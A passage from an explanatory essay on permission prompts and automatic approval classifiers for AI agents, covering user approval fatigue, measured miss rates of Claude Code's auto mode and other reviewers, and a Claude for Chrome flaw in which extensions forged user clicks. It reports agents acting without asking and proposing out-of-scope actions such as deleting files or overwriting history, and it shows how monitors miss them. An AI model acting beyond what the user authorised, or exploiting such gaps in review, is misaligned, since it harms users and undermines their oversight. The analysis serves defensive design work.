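| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 120 s | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 129 s | 39.6% |

People who saw only ten prompts had about 12 seconds for each instead of 8, but still blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. The group with rules did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel that the checking was already done.

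Yan counts all of these approvals as failures of protection. That is too strict, because the unrequested actions included a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which some people may have welcomed. The study is better evidence of how readily people accept actions they didn't request than of whether they would stop a theft.

An approval setting also doesn't guarantee that the agent will ask. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had set that action to "Needs approval".

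### Letting a classifier approve

With automatic approval, a model reviews each call in the user's place. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, so neither the agent's arguments nor the text of a planted email can reach it directly. But this also means it can't see where a value came from. If the assistant proposes sending the lease to an address the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the address came from the contact list or from a stranger.

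Anthropic first tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

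The classifier has a quick first stage that missed only 6.6% of those real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second stage reviews the flagged calls and clears most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. Part of the 17% therefore comes from trying to interrupt people less often.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only six of those, so adding an average reviewer would have helped very little. After two weeks of attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic improved the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

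An independent test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave much worse results. They ran three coding agents on tasks such as deleting old files and recorded what the agents' automatic reviewers allowed. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of permitted actions.

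These tasks involved no attacker, and the reviewers often had no way of knowing the right answer. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool result. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying to delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule, the reviewers' miss rates on those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help.

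For planted text, the benefit of automatic review depends on the agent. In the Trajectory Labs test mentioned earlier, Codex's automatic reviewer cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

### Did the user really click?

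All of this assumes that the approval comes from the user. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security reported that Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, accepted clicks that no person had made as requests to start certain tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), users in the default mode still had to click a box to approve these tasks, but those who had switched on "Act without asking" did not.

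Approval therefore has to be authenticated outside both the web page and the model, since an attacker may be able to influence either. A separate system dialog could do this if other programs can't operate it. CSO's *Claude in Chrome is taking orders from the wrong extensions* reports that, after an earlier flaw in the same product, the security company LayerX recommended tying each approval to one specific action and a single-use token.

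Anthropic's response was incomplete. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) states that the company acknowledged Manifold's reports within a day and then closed them as resolved. Anthropic had already limited outside requests to a fixed set of tasks, but this did not restrict which extensions could make them. TechRadar (2026) reports that the weakness was still there eight updates later, in the version released on 7 July. OffSeq's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious extensions trigger AI actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic was tracking it as part of a broader issue.

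Claude Code's settings are better protected against forged consent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if a project's own settings file is set to turn off permission checks, the session starts with manual approval instead. This matters because a stranger may have written the file.

### An invented example: 200 prompts a day or 5

Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 200 times a day, and one of the requests is harmful. The user spends about 8 seconds on each request, as Yan's participants who approved every action did. A second design asks only 5 times a day, including the same harmful request, and the user spends about 33 seconds on each, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with the best screen did. The daily totals are invented.

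| | 200 prompts | 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of prompts | 0.5% | 20% |
| Reviewing time at 8 seconds each | 27 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Reviewing time at 33 seconds each | 1 hour 50 minutes | 2 minutes 45 seconds |
| Time for each prompt in a 10-minute budget | 3 seconds | 2 minutes |

The second design certainly saves the user time, which makes careful reading possible, but we don't know whether the user would catch the harmful request more often. If the user refuses it 14% of the time in both designs, the second is more convenient but no safer. Anthropic's experiment suggests that detection improves with fewer prompts, but Yan's gives no sign of this. Neither experiment followed people for months with one harmful request a day, and most real users would see harmful requests far less often.

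The example also assumes that the harmful request reaches the user. If a classifier chooses the 5 prompts and misses a share $m$ of harmful actions, and the user refuses a share $d$ of those that arrive, the chance of stopping one is

$$P(\text{stop}) = (1-m) \times d$$

With both $m$ and $d$ at 17%, the system stops 14% of attacks. A classifier that blocked the same actions without asking would stop 83%. The values of $m$ and $d$ come from different tests, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that letting a person overrule a good check can remove most of its benefit. The person is there to approve harmless actions that the classifier blocked by mistake, but may also approve an attack.

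### Human approval or firm limits?

The best argument for asking a person is that only the user knows some of the relevant facts. No program can tell from the records whether the user wants to pay a deposit today, or whether the landlord mentioned a new address on the phone. Yang and colleagues found that automatic reviewers tend to fail on such questions.

But the user can often supply those facts before the task starts. When Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope in the request and reran the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Writing one sentence about scope at the start may be a better use of the user's attention than answering dozens of approval requests later, at least when nobody is attacking the agent.

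Firm limits on what an agent can do work even when the user is tired or busy. In a May 2026 post, Anthropic argued for such limits instead of relying on supervision, because people pay less attention to each approval as the number of approvals grows. Hossain and colleagues also tested using their record of each file's history to block actions automatically, without asking a person. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another, while each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120.

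Someone still has to write these limits. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that required little effort from the user, defined its rules formally and enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. The commercial agents they tried mostly offered a choice between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely inspect or control.

I would use firm limits for anything the task never needs, especially if it can't be undone, and save approval for the few decisions that depend on what the user wants. A firm limit could stop the mail assistant from sending tax records to anyone outside the contact list, even if the user approves it, while the assistant would still ask before accepting a new lease. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is sensible for someone who reads each command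 closely, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that few people do so for long.
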